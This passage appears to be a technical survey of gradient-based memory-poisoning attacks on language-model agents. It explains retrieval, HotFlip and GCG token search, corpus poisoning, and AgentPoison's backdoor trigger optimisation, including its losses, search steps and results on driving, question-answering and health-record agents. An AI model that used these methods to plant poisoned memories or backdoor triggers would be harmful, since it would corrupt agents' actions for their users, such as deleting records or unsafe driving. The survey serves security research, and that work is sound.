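# Gradient-based attacks on language-model agents with memory, and how the number of stored entries affects them

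## How an agent's memory works and where an attacker can act

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as calling a tool, sending a message or answering a question. The model keeps nothing between conversations, so any information it uses about a user has to be in its prompt, the text it receives as input. Because prompts have a limited length, many agents keep records of past interactions, called memory entries, in a long-term memory. When a new query arrives, the agent searches this memory and copies the entries that look most relevant into the prompt, where they influence the model's next answer or action.

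Memory poisoning means planting an entry that changes the agent's later behaviour. In ordinary prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a source such as a webpage, and they work only while the page is in the prompt. A poisoned entry only has to be written once, and the agent can then retrieve it in session after session, even though the page is no longer in the prompt. Dash, Ge and colleagues point to incidents involving Google's Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026).

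Some attackers write the planted text by hand or have another language model draft it. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker computes some of the wording. A gradient is the rate at which a numerical score changes when the input changes slightly, so an attacker who can compute gradients through a model can use them to look for the words that change the score the most. The score might measure how closely a planted entry resembles a future query, or how probable the attacker's preferred answer is. Which score is more useful to the attacker depends on how the memory works.

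### From an interaction to the prompt

Suppose a user of a travel assistant complains at length about a late flight and mentions in passing that she likes aisle seats. The agent saves that preference only if something triggers a write to memory. Dash and colleagues distinguish four triggers: an explicit instruction to remember something; a standing rule in the agent's system prompt to save whatever seems useful; compaction, where the agent summarises a conversation that has grown too long; and the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the first case the agent simply stores what it is told to store, but in the other three a model judges what is worth keeping.

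Many systems add a memory extraction step, in which a language model selects and rewrites parts of the interaction before storing them. For example, a long complaint may be stored only as "prefers aisle seats." This step can remove or change an attacker's carefully chosen words. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed triggers that survive it.

An encoder, usually a much smaller neural network than the agent's language model, then turns the entry into an embedding: a vector, typically of several hundred numbers. Texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Weeks later the user asks the assistant to book a flight to Lisbon. The same encoder embeds this query, and the agent compares it with every stored entry by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

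cos(q, m) = E(q) · E(m) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(m)‖)

Here q is the query, m is the entry, and E is the encoder. The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In top-k retrieval, the agent returns the k entries with the highest values.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), whose attack AgentPoison optimises a trigger for an agent's memory, use this formula for a store of key–value pairs. The key is an earlier query, the value is what the agent did about it, and the comparison runs between the new query and the keys. (Their text has the agent take the keys with the "minimum" value, evidently a slip for the maximum.)

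An invented example of a small memory store with two-dimensional vectors shows how this works. Entries A and B are benign, meaning they come from ordinary use, and entry P is poisoned. The plain query about Lisbon has the vector (3, 4). The second query adds a trigger to the same request. A trigger is a short sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the attacker designed to make the agent retrieve P. Here it moves the query's vector to (−3, 4).

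| Entry | Vector | Cosine with plain query | Cosine with triggered query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: prefers aisle seats | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| B: has a peanut allergy | (5, 0) | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| P: poisoned entry | (−4, 3) | 0.00 | 0.96 |

For entry A and the plain query, the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. With k = 2, the plain query retrieves A and B, and the user notices nothing odd. The triggered query retrieves P and A. The agent adds the retrieved entries to the prompt alongside the query, and the model answers or acts based on the full prompt.

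To be retrieved, P had to outrank the other entries, but it did not need to reach a particular score. Any benign entry in the store could therefore displace it, and a similar entry about flights was more likely to do so than one about peanuts.

### Memories that change through use

The procedure so far resembles retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model receives passages from a collection of documents. A company might index its manuals once and leave them unchanged for months, whereas an agent's memory grows with each conversation, and the software may merge, revise or delete existing entries. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *InjecMEM* that these changes make attacks designed for a fixed index brittle, because as new entries arrive, the poisoned one lands in a different part of the prompt each time, next to different entries.

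Five systems recur in the attack literature, and they differ in how much they alter what they store.

- Mem0 extracts salient facts from a conversation and has a language model choose, for each, whether to add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, describe it.
- A-Mem keeps structured notes with tags and summaries and links them to one another. A new note can lead to changes in older ones.
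- LangMem, the memory component of the LangChain software framework, converts a stream of conversation into structured records.
- MemoryOS keeps recent exchanges in a short queue, moves older ones into segments grouped by topic, and holds user profiles in a third tier.
- MemGPT borrows from computer operating systems: it moves material between the limited prompt and a larger external store, which it searches by similarity.

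MemoryOS also shows that cosine similarity need not be the only signal. As Tian and colleagues set it out, an exchange that leaves the queue joins any segment for which

λ × (cosine similarity) + (1 − λ) × (keyword overlap)

exceeds a threshold, with λ between 0 and 1 setting the balance. Retrieval then runs in two stages, first choosing the best segments and afterwards the best exchanges within them. Everything in the short queue enters the prompt regardless. An attacker who optimises only the embedding has therefore dealt with only part of the score.

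Some agents load their memory without searching it. Dash and colleagues tested one such agent, HERMES, which loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, and OpenClaw, which retrieves entries only when it calls a search tool. Averaged over types of attack, a successfully written entry influenced a later session in 64.7% of cases on HERMES and 17.4% on OpenClaw. The two agents differ in other ways too, but a poisoned entry in HERMES's memory reaches the prompt without having to outrank other entries.

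### Who can write, and which model they can see into

Published attacks differ widely in what they assume the attacker can do. The strongest attackers can write directly to the store. Chen and colleagues let the attacker add a small number of finished entries to an otherwise clean database. They argue that a third party may host the memory, or that the agent may draw on a source outsiders can edit, such as Wikipedia. These entries are stored exactly as written, so the attacker doesn't have to get them through extraction. Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can only chat with the agent cannot write to the store directly.

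The second level is ordinary conversation. Tian and colleagues allow the attacker a single interaction and rely on the agent to log it; the attacker cannot read or edit the store. An earlier attack of this kind, MINJA (2025), uses a series of queries to get the agent to generate the malicious record itself. Such attacks can harm other people when memory is shared, as Wang and colleagues point out, whereas a person chatting with a private assistant poisons only their own memory. A workplace assistant in a Slack channel may keep one store for all the channel's members, so a message from any member, or from a hijacked account, can affect replies to the others.

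Where each user has a separate store, the attacker can still act through outside content that the agent reads, such as webpages, emails, shared documents, code repositories and tool output. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) models the user's input as a query plus an attached document and lets the attacker control only the document. The attacker cannot see the model, the system prompt or the memory, and is absent from the later conversation in which the entry takes effect. Repairing the outside source may not remove what the agent has already stored. Tian and colleagues give the example of a compromised tool that returns a malicious email, where the record stays in memory after someone fixes the tool.

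Access to the store is separate from access to the agent's embedding model and language model. White-box access to a model means that the attacker can compute gradients through it, and having this access to one model does not provide it for the other. With white-box access to the embedding model, an attacker can adjust words so that the poisoned entry and the triggered query lie close together in embedding space, which makes the entry more likely to be retrieved. With white-box access to the language model, the attacker can adjust words to make the desired output more probable once the entry is in the prompt. An attacker who lacks the victim's embedding model may optimise on a surrogate model that they control and hope that the result transfers.

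| Work | How the entry gets in | Embedding model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Direct writing | White-box | Output probabilities, or an estimate from samples |
| Wang and colleagues | Conversation or outside content | Surrogate | Black box |
| Tian and colleagues | One interaction | Black box | White-box |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Outside content | Black box | Black box |
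| Dash and colleagues | Outside content | Black box | Black box |

The attacker in *InjecMEM* is very weak with respect to the memory but very strong with respect to the generator. Tian and colleagues chose this combination to separate the memory's weaknesses from uncertainty about the language model. The choice is reasonable for an experiment, but it makes their results a poor guide to what an outsider could do to an agent running on a closed model.

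### Three stages, and how to count them

To work, a poisoned entry has to get into memory, come back for a relevant query, and then change what the agent does. Pulipaka and colleagues write end-to-end success as the joint occurrence of these three events. By the ordinary rules of probability it follows that

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, given stored) × P(acted on, given stored and retrieved).

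End-to-end attack success is the share of all relevant cases that end as the attacker wanted. It is the product of the injection success rate, a retrieval success rate, and conditional attack success.

In *InjecMEM*'s tests on MemoryOS, the agent retrieved the poisoned record for 46.5% of relevant queries and gave the attacker's output in 76.6% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 35.6%, the joint rate that Tian and colleagues report. On MemGPT the rates were 37.2% and 48.6%, or 18.1% overall. The tests start from a logged interaction, so there is no separate factor for storage.

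An attack that gets into memory much more often may be only slightly more likely to influence a later session. On OpenClaw, Dash and colleagues compared explicit commands to store something with conditional commands, which took effect only after the user gave some common affirmative reply. The conditional commands got into memory nearly four times as often (67.9% of cases against 18.3%), but the resulting entries influenced a later session only 13.8% of the time, against 44.2% for entries from explicit commands. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 9.4% for conditional commands and 8.1% for explicit ones.

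Measuring the stages separately is still useful when few injections succeed. In the part of Pulipaka and colleagues' test that aimed at agent actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 yielded only 15 successful injections, far too few to estimate what happens afterwards. They therefore ran the later stages on samples of equal size for each model and reported end-to-end rates separately. However, readers can easily mistake a conditional rate for an overall one. Their abstract gives 60–89% as the share of successful retrievals that led to the attacker's intended action, but their introduction gives the same range for a different quantity, the rate at which injected memories were retrieved.

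Papers also use the same label for different rates. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of attempts that reach memory, which most others would call injection success, and "retrieval success rate" for later behaviour given a successful write. Wang and colleagues report injection, retrieval and attack success in adjacent columns, and their attack success is already an end-to-end rate. In one row for LangMem the three values are 0.91, 0.90 and 0.83, so the end-to-end rate is 0.83 rather than their product, 0.68. The values never rise from one column to the next in their main results, which suggests that the columns are cumulative. The conditional rates would then be the ratios between columns, which in this row are about 0.99 for retrieval after storage and 0.92 for action after retrieval.

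The most consequential disagreement is over what counts as a successful retrieval. Chen and colleagues require every retrieved entry to be poisoned, while Wang and colleagues require only that the poisoned entry be among the top k. In the toy store, the triggered query with k = 2 returned P and A, which fails the first rule but meets the second. If the store's contents are fixed, a larger k can only make Wang and colleagues' criterion easier to meet and Chen and colleagues' harder, and a lone poisoned entry can satisfy the stricter rule only when k = 1. Two attacks with 80% retrieval rates under different definitions may therefore differ considerably in strength.

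## 2017 to 2023: using gradients to choose words, and the first attacks on retrieval

Gradients describe the effect of small changes to an input, but text can only change in discrete steps, such as replacing one word with another. Researchers first worked around this in attacks on text classifiers, and by 2020 they were using the same techniques against retrieval.

### Why ordinary gradient descent does not work on text

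Each pixel in an image is a number. If the gradient shows that making a pixel slightly brighter would lower the attacker's loss (a score the attacker wants to minimize), the attacker can do that, compute the gradient again and take another small step. This is gradient descent, and every intermediate result is still an image.

A language model replaces each token with a vector from a table, so an attacker can compute a gradient for the token at any position. These token vectors differ from the embeddings in the previous section, which each represent a whole text. The table has only some tens of thousands of rows, so almost every point in the vector space belongs to no token. For example, a small step away from the vector for "aisle" does not lead to a slightly different word. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, warn that descent in this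 space can end far from any valid text. Replacing the end point with the nearest real tokens may then lose whatever the descent gained.

Early methods that used continuous stand-ins for tokens did badly on hard targets. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested two of them, PEZ and GBDA, on two open models. Neither method found an input that made either model output any of 100 target strings exactly.

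An attacker also can't try every possible text. For a passage of 30 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,500, Su and colleagues put the number of possible passages at about 10^135. Even testing every way to replace a single token would take 30 × 32,500 = 975,000 runs of the model, and the attacker would have to repeat this after each replacement.

### HotFlip: estimating every replacement at once

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to estimate the effect of all these replacements from one gradient. Fix every token except one, and write the loss as a function L of the vector at that position. Let w_u be the vector of the current token u, and w_v the vector of a possible replacement v. Near w_u, the loss is roughly a flat slope:

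L(w_v) ≈ L(w_u) + g · (w_v − w_u)

Here g is the gradient of L at w_u. Replacing u by v therefore changes the loss by about

g · (w_v − w_u).

The term g · w_u is the same for every candidate, so the attacker can rank the candidates by g · w_v alone, computing it for every v with a single multiplication of the token table by the gradient. The attacker runs the model forward once to get the loss and backward once to get the gradients at all positions.

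Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the estimate in a different form. They represented each token as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. Replacing u with v changes entry u from 1 to 0 and entry v from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is its derivative with respect to entry v minus its derivative with respect to entry u. The model multiplies the one-hot vector by the table to get the token vector, so by the chain rule the derivative with respect to entry v is g · w_v, which makes the two forms equivalent.

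Their first target was a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. The attacker could change at most 10% of the characters and tried to raise the loss on the correct topic. (Most later attackers instead lower a loss on the output they want, which only reverses the sign.) After these changes, the classifier gave a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories.

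Whole words were much harder to replace, because Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to keep the meaning the same for a human reader. They required each replacement to be close in meaning to the original word and the same part of speech. They found only 41 successful examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had got right. An attacker who plants a new passage in a store has no original text to stay close to, and the retrieval attacks below dropped the requirement to preserve meaning.

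### When the estimate picks the wrong token

The estimate assumes that the slope at the current token stays the same all the way to the replacement. Token vectors can lie far apart, so this assumption can fail badly. Take an invented loss over two-dimensional token vectors:

L(w) = ½(w₁ + 1)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

The current token sits at (0, 0), where the loss is 0.625 and the gradient is g = (1, −0.5). Two replacements are available.

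| Replacement | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −0.5 |
| (−3, 2) | −4 | +2.5 |

For (−3, 2), the predicted change is 1 × (−3) + (−0.5) × 2 = −4. The true loss there is ½ × (−2)² + ½ × 1.5² = 3.125, which is 2.5 higher than before. The loss is lowest at (−1, 0.5), so this replacement is in roughly the right direction but much too far away. In this example the error equals half the squared distance between the two tokens, so it is 0.5 for the near token and 6.5 for the far one. An attacker who relied only on the gradient would choose the far token and increase the loss.

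The remedy is to use the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then run the model on each one and compare the true losses. In an attack on retrieval, Su and colleagues found that the gradient's first choice was the best replacement only 9% of the time, but its top ten included the best replacement 58% of the time.

### From universal triggers to GCG

Ebrahimi and colleagues altered one text at a time. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short sequence that would work when added to any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs, shortlisted tokens for each position, and scored combinations by their actual loss. Three added words, chosen using one set of reviews and tested on another, cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Later attacks on agents' memories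 also use triggers designed to work across many inputs.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used a similar search for a benign purpose, finding prompts that bring out what a model already knows. Their method picks one position at a time, shortlists the tokens with the best estimates there, and tests each one by running the model. With a prompt found this way, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of film reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

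Zou and colleagues extended this search to all positions at once and named the result Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attacker chooses a target output y, and the loss for an input x is

L(x) = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of y in turn. If a three-token target has probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the loss is about 4.6. A replacement that raises the last probability to 0.4 lowers the loss to about 3.2. Each step of GCG has four parts:

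1. Compute the gradient at every position the attacker may change, and list the most promising tokens for each position.
2. Draw a batch of candidates at random, each with one position changed to a token from that position's list.
3. Run the model on every candidate to get its exact loss.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss.

In their main comparison, Zou and colleagues optimised 20 tokens, with a list of 256 possible replacements for each token and batches of 512 candidates. Each step therefore tested at most a tenth of the 5,120 listed replacements, and 500 steps required 256,000 evaluations. Their published algorithm keeps the best candidate in each batch even if it is worse than the current sequence, so the loss can rise between steps.

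Searching all positions made a large difference. With the same number of evaluations per step, GCG produced the exact target string in 88% of cases on the open model Vicuna-7B, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 57% and 3%. AutoPrompt probably does worse because it uses a whole batch on one position, which wastes the batch if that position already has a good token.

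GCG became famous because text optimised on open models also changed the behaviour of commercial chatbots. In the original tests, text optimised on Vicuna models succeeded in 34.3% of cases on GPT-3.5, but Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) later measured 10% on GPT-3.5 and 1% on the newer GPT-4o in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. A low loss also does not guarantee the intended behaviour, because a model can begin with the target words and then continue harmlessly (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025, *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*).

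### Corpus poisoning

The same search works for any score with a gradient, including the similarity between a query and a stored text. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) used gradients to write texts that were unrelated to a query but that a model scored as similar to it. In document retrieval, this moved the median rank of irrelevant documents from 1,000 to around 10.

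Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, set a harder goal. Each planted passage had to come up for many queries, including queries that the attacker had never seen. They assumed white-box access to the retriever and a set of training queries from the same source as the test queries. For a set Q of queries, the attacker looks for the passage a that maximises the average similarity

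(1/|Q|) Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a),

where E_q is the encoder for queries and E_p the encoder for passages. This score is an inner product, which doesn't divide by the lengths of the vectors as cosine similarity does. The average also equals the inner product of E_p(a) with the mean of the query embeddings, so the attacker is really aiming at one point. If the queries are about basketball and plant diseases, their mean may be close to neither topic.

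Zhong and colleagues therefore clustered the queries with k-means, which groups nearby vectors, and made one passage for each cluster. Each passage had 50 tokens and started as a random passage from the corpus. At each of 5,000 steps, they took a batch of 64 queries and a random position in the passage, used the gradient to shortlist 100 tokens for that position, and kept the one that gave the highest true similarity.

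They counted an attack on a query as successful if at least one planted passage was among the top 20 results, a generous cutoff. This resembles the lenient criterion that Wang and colleagues later used for agents. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) uses the same criterion to test newer retrievers.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives success rates in per cent on Natural Questions, a set of questions with a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Each cell gives the published figure, then the reproduced one. The reproduced figures for 1 and 10 passages are means of five runs, and those for 50 passages come from a single run.

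| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 / 80.1 | 98.1 / 97.2 | 99.4 / 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 / 48.4 | 52.5 / 84.0 | 80.9 / 96.0 |
| DPR-nq | 0.0 / 0.0 | 3.8 / 1.3 | 18.8 / 7.0 |
| DPR-mul | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.6 / 7.0 | 28.3 / 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 / 1.0 | 14.7 / 14.3 | 34.3 / 34.5 |

The choice of retriever affects the results in the table more than anything else. Contriever was trained without labelled pairs of questions and answers, and a single planted passage reached its top 20 results for most queries. The other four retrievers were trained on labelled pairs, and DPR and ANCE in particular were far harder to attack. Planting more passages made the attack more successful on every retriever Zhong and colleagues tried. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the corpus, they reached the top 20 for at least half of the test queries on each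 one.

The reproduction mostly agrees with the original, except for Contriever-ms, a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO, a dataset of web searches. Li and colleagues suspect that the published 0.5% contains a typing error, but they received no reply when they asked. A single typing error cannot fully explain the difference, because the reproduced rates are also much higher than the published ones for 10 and 50 passages.

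### Running time, and the luck of a single passage

The original code took about four hours on one GPU to make one passage, or about 200 hours for 50 passages. Li and colleagues cut this to 15 minutes per passage. Their version averages the query embeddings beforehand and compares the passage only with that average, instead of computing the similarity and its gradient separately for each query in the batch. Success rates stayed about the same or improved for most retrievers.

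With a single passage, however, the faster version's results depended heavily on the random seed. On Contriever, its success rate averaged 73.1% with a standard deviation of 19.9 percentage points, compared with a standard deviation of 2.7 points for the original code. On Contriever-ms, the standard deviations were 21.2 points for the faster version and 1.3 for the original. With ten passages, the faster version's standard deviation fell to 0.4 points on Contriever and 2.3 on Contriever-ms.

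Li and colleagues attribute the spread to the random starting passage and to the use of one gradient where the original code adds up many. The second cause is doubtful. For inner products, the gradient for the mean query equals the mean of the gradients for the separate queries, so both versions should rank the candidates in the same order when given the same batch. Another difference between the two programs, perhaps in how they choose batches, may be responsible.

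Whatever causes the spread in results, one run is weak evidence about an attack that plants a single entry, as many attacks on agent memory do. The spread also gives the victim little protection, because an attacker could use the faster version to make 16 passages in the time the original code takes to make one, then keep the one that does best on the training queries.

### What the passages exploit

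Because an inner product grows with the length of the vectors, a passage with a very long embedding can score well with many different queries, even if the embedding does not point closely towards any of them. Zhong and colleagues found that their passages for Contriever had unusually long embeddings. In a related test, Li and colleagues measured an average length of 8.51 for planted passages and 1.69 for normal ones. At those lengths, a planted passage with a cosine of 0.2 scores slightly higher than a normal passage with a cosine of 1. On Dragon+, a retriever that resisted the attack better, the average lengths were 70.87 for planted passages and 65.65 for normal ones.

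This matters for agents because the memory systems in the previous section compare entries by cosine. When Zhong and colleagues ranked their existing passages in a way equivalent to cosine, success on Contriever fell from 99.4% to zero. But they had optimised those passages for the inner product, so the test does not show how well an attack designed for cosine would do. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) reports one such attack, which used HotFlip to optimise each text to point in the same direction as a single target query under the BGE encoder. The texts reached an average cosine of 0.77 with their targets, and for 92% of the targets, one text was enough to enter the top results. Cosine similarity therefore stops attackers from gaining rank through vector length, but individual queries are still open to attack.

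The passages also worked on subjects they weren't optimised for. Zhong and colleagues optimised 50 passages for Contriever on Natural Questions and inserted them into other collections. At least one was retrieved for 94.1% of queries about finance and 76.1% of queries in a collection of scientific papers. The scientific figure fell to 28.6% when each query could retrieve only the passage made for the nearest cluster, so many of the successes came from passages made for other clusters.

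Li and colleagues showed that the attacker does not always need example queries. They clustered the corpus passages and aimed the planted passages at the cluster centres. In two small collections, of 8,674 and 57,638 passages, they planted about one and six passages respectively (0.01% of the corpus). These reached over 80% of queries on both versions of Contriever, but the attack had little effect on DPR and Dragon+.

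The attack usually failed against retrievers other than the one it was optimized for. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between similar models and no successes between different families, and Li and colleagues measured transfer rates that were mostly 0.0%. The passages also failed completely against BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by shared keywords. An attacker who has to rely on a surrogate model would therefore rarely succeed with this version of the method.

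It is also harder to get a passage retrieved when it must carry a specific message. In one test, Zhong and colleagues fixed a short piece of misinformation at the start of each passage and optimised only the remaining tokens. On Contriever, the success rate dropped from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage, and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. Later search methods have made such passages more effective, at least for narrower targets. In *TROPT* (2026), ten passages with the attacker's content and an optimised ending appeared in the top results for most queries about Harry Potter, in a corpus of about eight million passages.

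## 2024: AgentPoison optimises a trigger for an agent's memory

*AGENTPOISON*, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, lets the attacker change queries as well as plant entries in the agent's memory. In corpus poisoning, the attacker cannot change the queries, so the planted passage has to resemble them. Here the attacker puts the same trigger into the planted entries and into later queries, and optimises it so that any query containing it gets an embedding far from the ordinary entries in memory. The entries nearest to a triggered query are then mostly poisoned, and queries without the trigger rarely come close to those entries. Security researchers call this a backdoor because the agent behaves normally until the trigger appears.

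### What the attacker can do

The attacker can write a few entries directly to the store and has white-box access to the embedding model. The key of each planted entry is an ordinary query with the trigger x inserted, and its value contains the response the attacker wants the agent to imitate.

The attacker has two goals. The first is to maximise the share of triggered queries that lead to a chosen malicious action a_m:

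E_q [ 1( LLM(q ⊕ x, R(q ⊕ x)) = a_m ) ]

Here q ⊕ x is the query with the trigger inserted at any position, R gives the entries the agent retrieves for that query, and 1(·) equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. E_q is an average over queries (elsewhere, E is the encoder). The second goal is that queries without the trigger still lead to the correct action.

The attacker also has to get the trigger into the query, which Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, notes requires access to the query channel, for example through control of the front end or a prompt injection. Gowda measured retrieval success of 1.00 with triggered queries and 0.25 with plain ones. An attacker who can rewrite queries freely has simpler ways to misdirect an agent, so AgentPoison is most useful to someone who can add a few harmless-looking words to a query but not explicit instructions.

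The planted records can also look harmless. For a driving agent, Chen and colleagues took genuine records in which the car had stopped, added the trigger to the key and left the action unchanged. The agent may then associate the trigger with stopping, but someone checking the recorded actions would find nothing wrong. For their other two agents, the researchers changed the recorded outputs, which they concede is easier to detect.

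### Two losses that move the embedding

The uniqueness loss pushes triggered queries away from the benign entries. The attacker groups the embeddings of the benign keys into N clusters with k-means, which gives the centres c₁ to c_N, and takes a sample Q of ordinary queries:

L_uni(x) = −(1 / (N|Q|)) Σₙ Σⱼ ‖E(qⱼ ⊕ x) − cₙ‖

The loss is minus the average distance between the triggered queries and the centres, so lowering it increases the distance. The attacker needs the contents of the victim's store, or a similar collection, to compute the loss.

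The compactness loss pulls the triggered queries together:

L_cpt(x) = (1/|Q|) Σⱼ ‖E(qⱼ ⊕ x) − Ē(x)‖

Ē(x) is the mean embedding of the triggered queries. The poisoned keys are themselves triggered queries, so when the embeddings cluster tightly, each new triggered query lands near them.

A made-up example shows why distance from the benign entries isn't enough. Suppose the benign centres are (4, 3) and (4, −3). Trigger X moves one query to (−4, 3) and another to (−4, −3). Trigger Y moves both queries to (−4, 3). The attacker plants one entry, made from the first query, at (−4, 3). The store also has an unusual benign entry at (0, −5).

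| | Trigger X | Trigger Y |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness loss | −9 | −9 |
| Compactness loss | 3 | 0 |
| Cosine of second query with poisoned entry | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Cosine of second query with benign entry at (0, −5) | 0.60 | −0.60 |

Both triggers move the queries equally far from the centres on average, but with X the second query retrieves the benign entry first.

A low uniqueness loss does not guarantee that the agent will retrieve the poisoned entries, for two reasons. First, the loss averages over all cluster centres, so a trigger can score well by being very far from most clusters even if it is right next to one, whose entries could then outrank the poisoned ones. Second, the loss uses straight-line distance, whereas the agents retrieve by cosine. The two measures agree if all embeddings have length 1, because the squared distance then equals 2 − 2 × cosine. Otherwise, a trigger can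 lower the loss just by making the embedding longer. In the example, doubling (−4, 3) to (−8, 6) lowers the loss from −9 to about −13.7 but leaves every cosine unchanged.

### Two losses that rule triggers out

The other two losses act as constraints. They don't describe a place in embedding space, but they exclude triggers that would fail at a later stage. The target generation loss is minus the average probability that the language model gives to the malicious action, once the retrieved entries are in its prompt:

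L_tar(x) = −(1/|Q|) Σⱼ p(a_m | qⱼ ⊕ x, R(qⱼ ⊕ x))

The coherence loss measures how unnatural the triggered query looks to a small language model, GPT-2:

L_coh(x) = −(1/T) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where t₁ to t_T are the tokens of the triggered query. Raising e to the power of this loss gives the perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is. The complete problem is to

minimise L_uni(x) + λ L_cpt(x), subject to L_tar(x) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(x) ≤ η_coh,

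where λ sets the weight of compactness and the two η values are thresholds.

Chen and colleagues list η_tar as 0.8. Taken literally, this threshold excludes nothing, because L_tar is minus a probability and so is never above 0. They presumably mean that the average probability must be at least 0.8, which would make the threshold −0.8.

If the language model does not reveal probabilities, the attacker can run the agent repeatedly and count how often it takes the malicious action. Chen and colleagues prove that a sufficient number of samples is

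N ≥ (64/ε²) (2d ln(12/ε) + ln(4/γ)),

where ε is the allowed error, γ the allowed probability of exceeding it, and d a measure of how complex the model's behaviour is. This grows only polynomially in 1/ε, but the guarantee is expensive. With ε = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and the smallest possible complexity, d = 1, the formula gives about 89,000 samples. An attacker would have to hope that far fewer are enough.

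### The search

The search adapts HotFlip's gradient estimate to these losses:

1. Start from a short text related to the agent's task, which a language model supplies.
2. Pick a random position in the trigger. Compute the gradient of L_uni + λL_cpt there, and shortlist the 500 tokens with the best estimated effect.
3. Sample 100 of these, favouring tokens that keep the query coherent. Discard any whose target generation loss misses the threshold, unless it is at least no worse than in the previous round.
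4. Keep the replacements with the lowest true value of L_uni + λL_cpt, provided that they don't make it worse, and repeat.

Step 3 includes the exception because most early candidates miss the threshold. The gradient passes only through the embedding model. The language model is used only to accept or reject candidates, so the attacker does not need white-box access to it.

Chen and colleagues describe the procedure as a beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once. However, their listed settings use a beam size of 1, so the search follows a single trigger and changes one token at a time. Unlike GCG, it never accepts a replacement that worsens the loss.

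### Three agents and twelve combinations

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three agents. Agent-Driver plans a car's movements from records of past driving. A ReAct agent uses Wikipedia passages to answer questions from StrategyQA, a dataset that requires several steps of common-sense reasoning. EHRAgent manages electronic health records.

| | Agent-Driver | ReAct on StrategyQA | EHRAgent |
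|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the store | about 23,000 | 10,000 | 700 |
| Poisoned entries | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| Tokens in the trigger | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Stated number of test cases | 250 | 229 | 100 |
| Outcome the attacker wants | Unsafe change of path | Wrong or unhelpful answer | Command that deletes data |

EHRAgent originally began with four entries, and the researchers enlarged its memory because almost every attack they tried worked on so small a store.

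AgentPoison tests each agent with GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 3, and with two types of retriever. A contrastive retriever learns to place matching pairs of texts closer together than mismatched ones. An end-to-end retriever learns jointly with the language model that uses its results. The three agents, two language models and two retriever types give twelve combinations.

Chen and colleagues use the strict retrieval rule, which counts a retrieval as successful only if every retrieved entry is poisoned, because an agent may filter what it retrieves. In Agent-Driver, for example, a language model selects the most relevant of the retrieved experiences, and it could select a benign one even if all the others were poisoned.

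### Comparison with four other attacks

The researchers compared AgentPoison with GCG, corpus poisoning, AutoDAN and BadChain. AutoDAN evolves readable text with a genetic algorithm, and BadChain plants examples with faulty reasoning steps that a trigger activates. The table shows results with GPT-3.5 and the contrastive retriever. Each cell gives retrieval success, then end-to-end attack success, in per cent.

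| Attack | Agent-Driver | ReAct on StrategyQA | EHRAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 18.5 / 37.8 | 40.2 / 38.4 | 9.4 / 45.8 |
| AutoDAN | 57.6 / 53.6 | 42.9 / 49.5 | 84.2 / 27.4 |
| Corpus poisoning | 55.8 / 48.7 | 52.8 / 48.9 | 96.9 / 51.1 |
| BadChain | 43.2 / 44.0 | 49.4 / 52.9 | 11.2 / 8.3 |
| AgentPoison | 80.0 / 56.8 | 65.5 / 58.6 | 98.9 / 58.3 |

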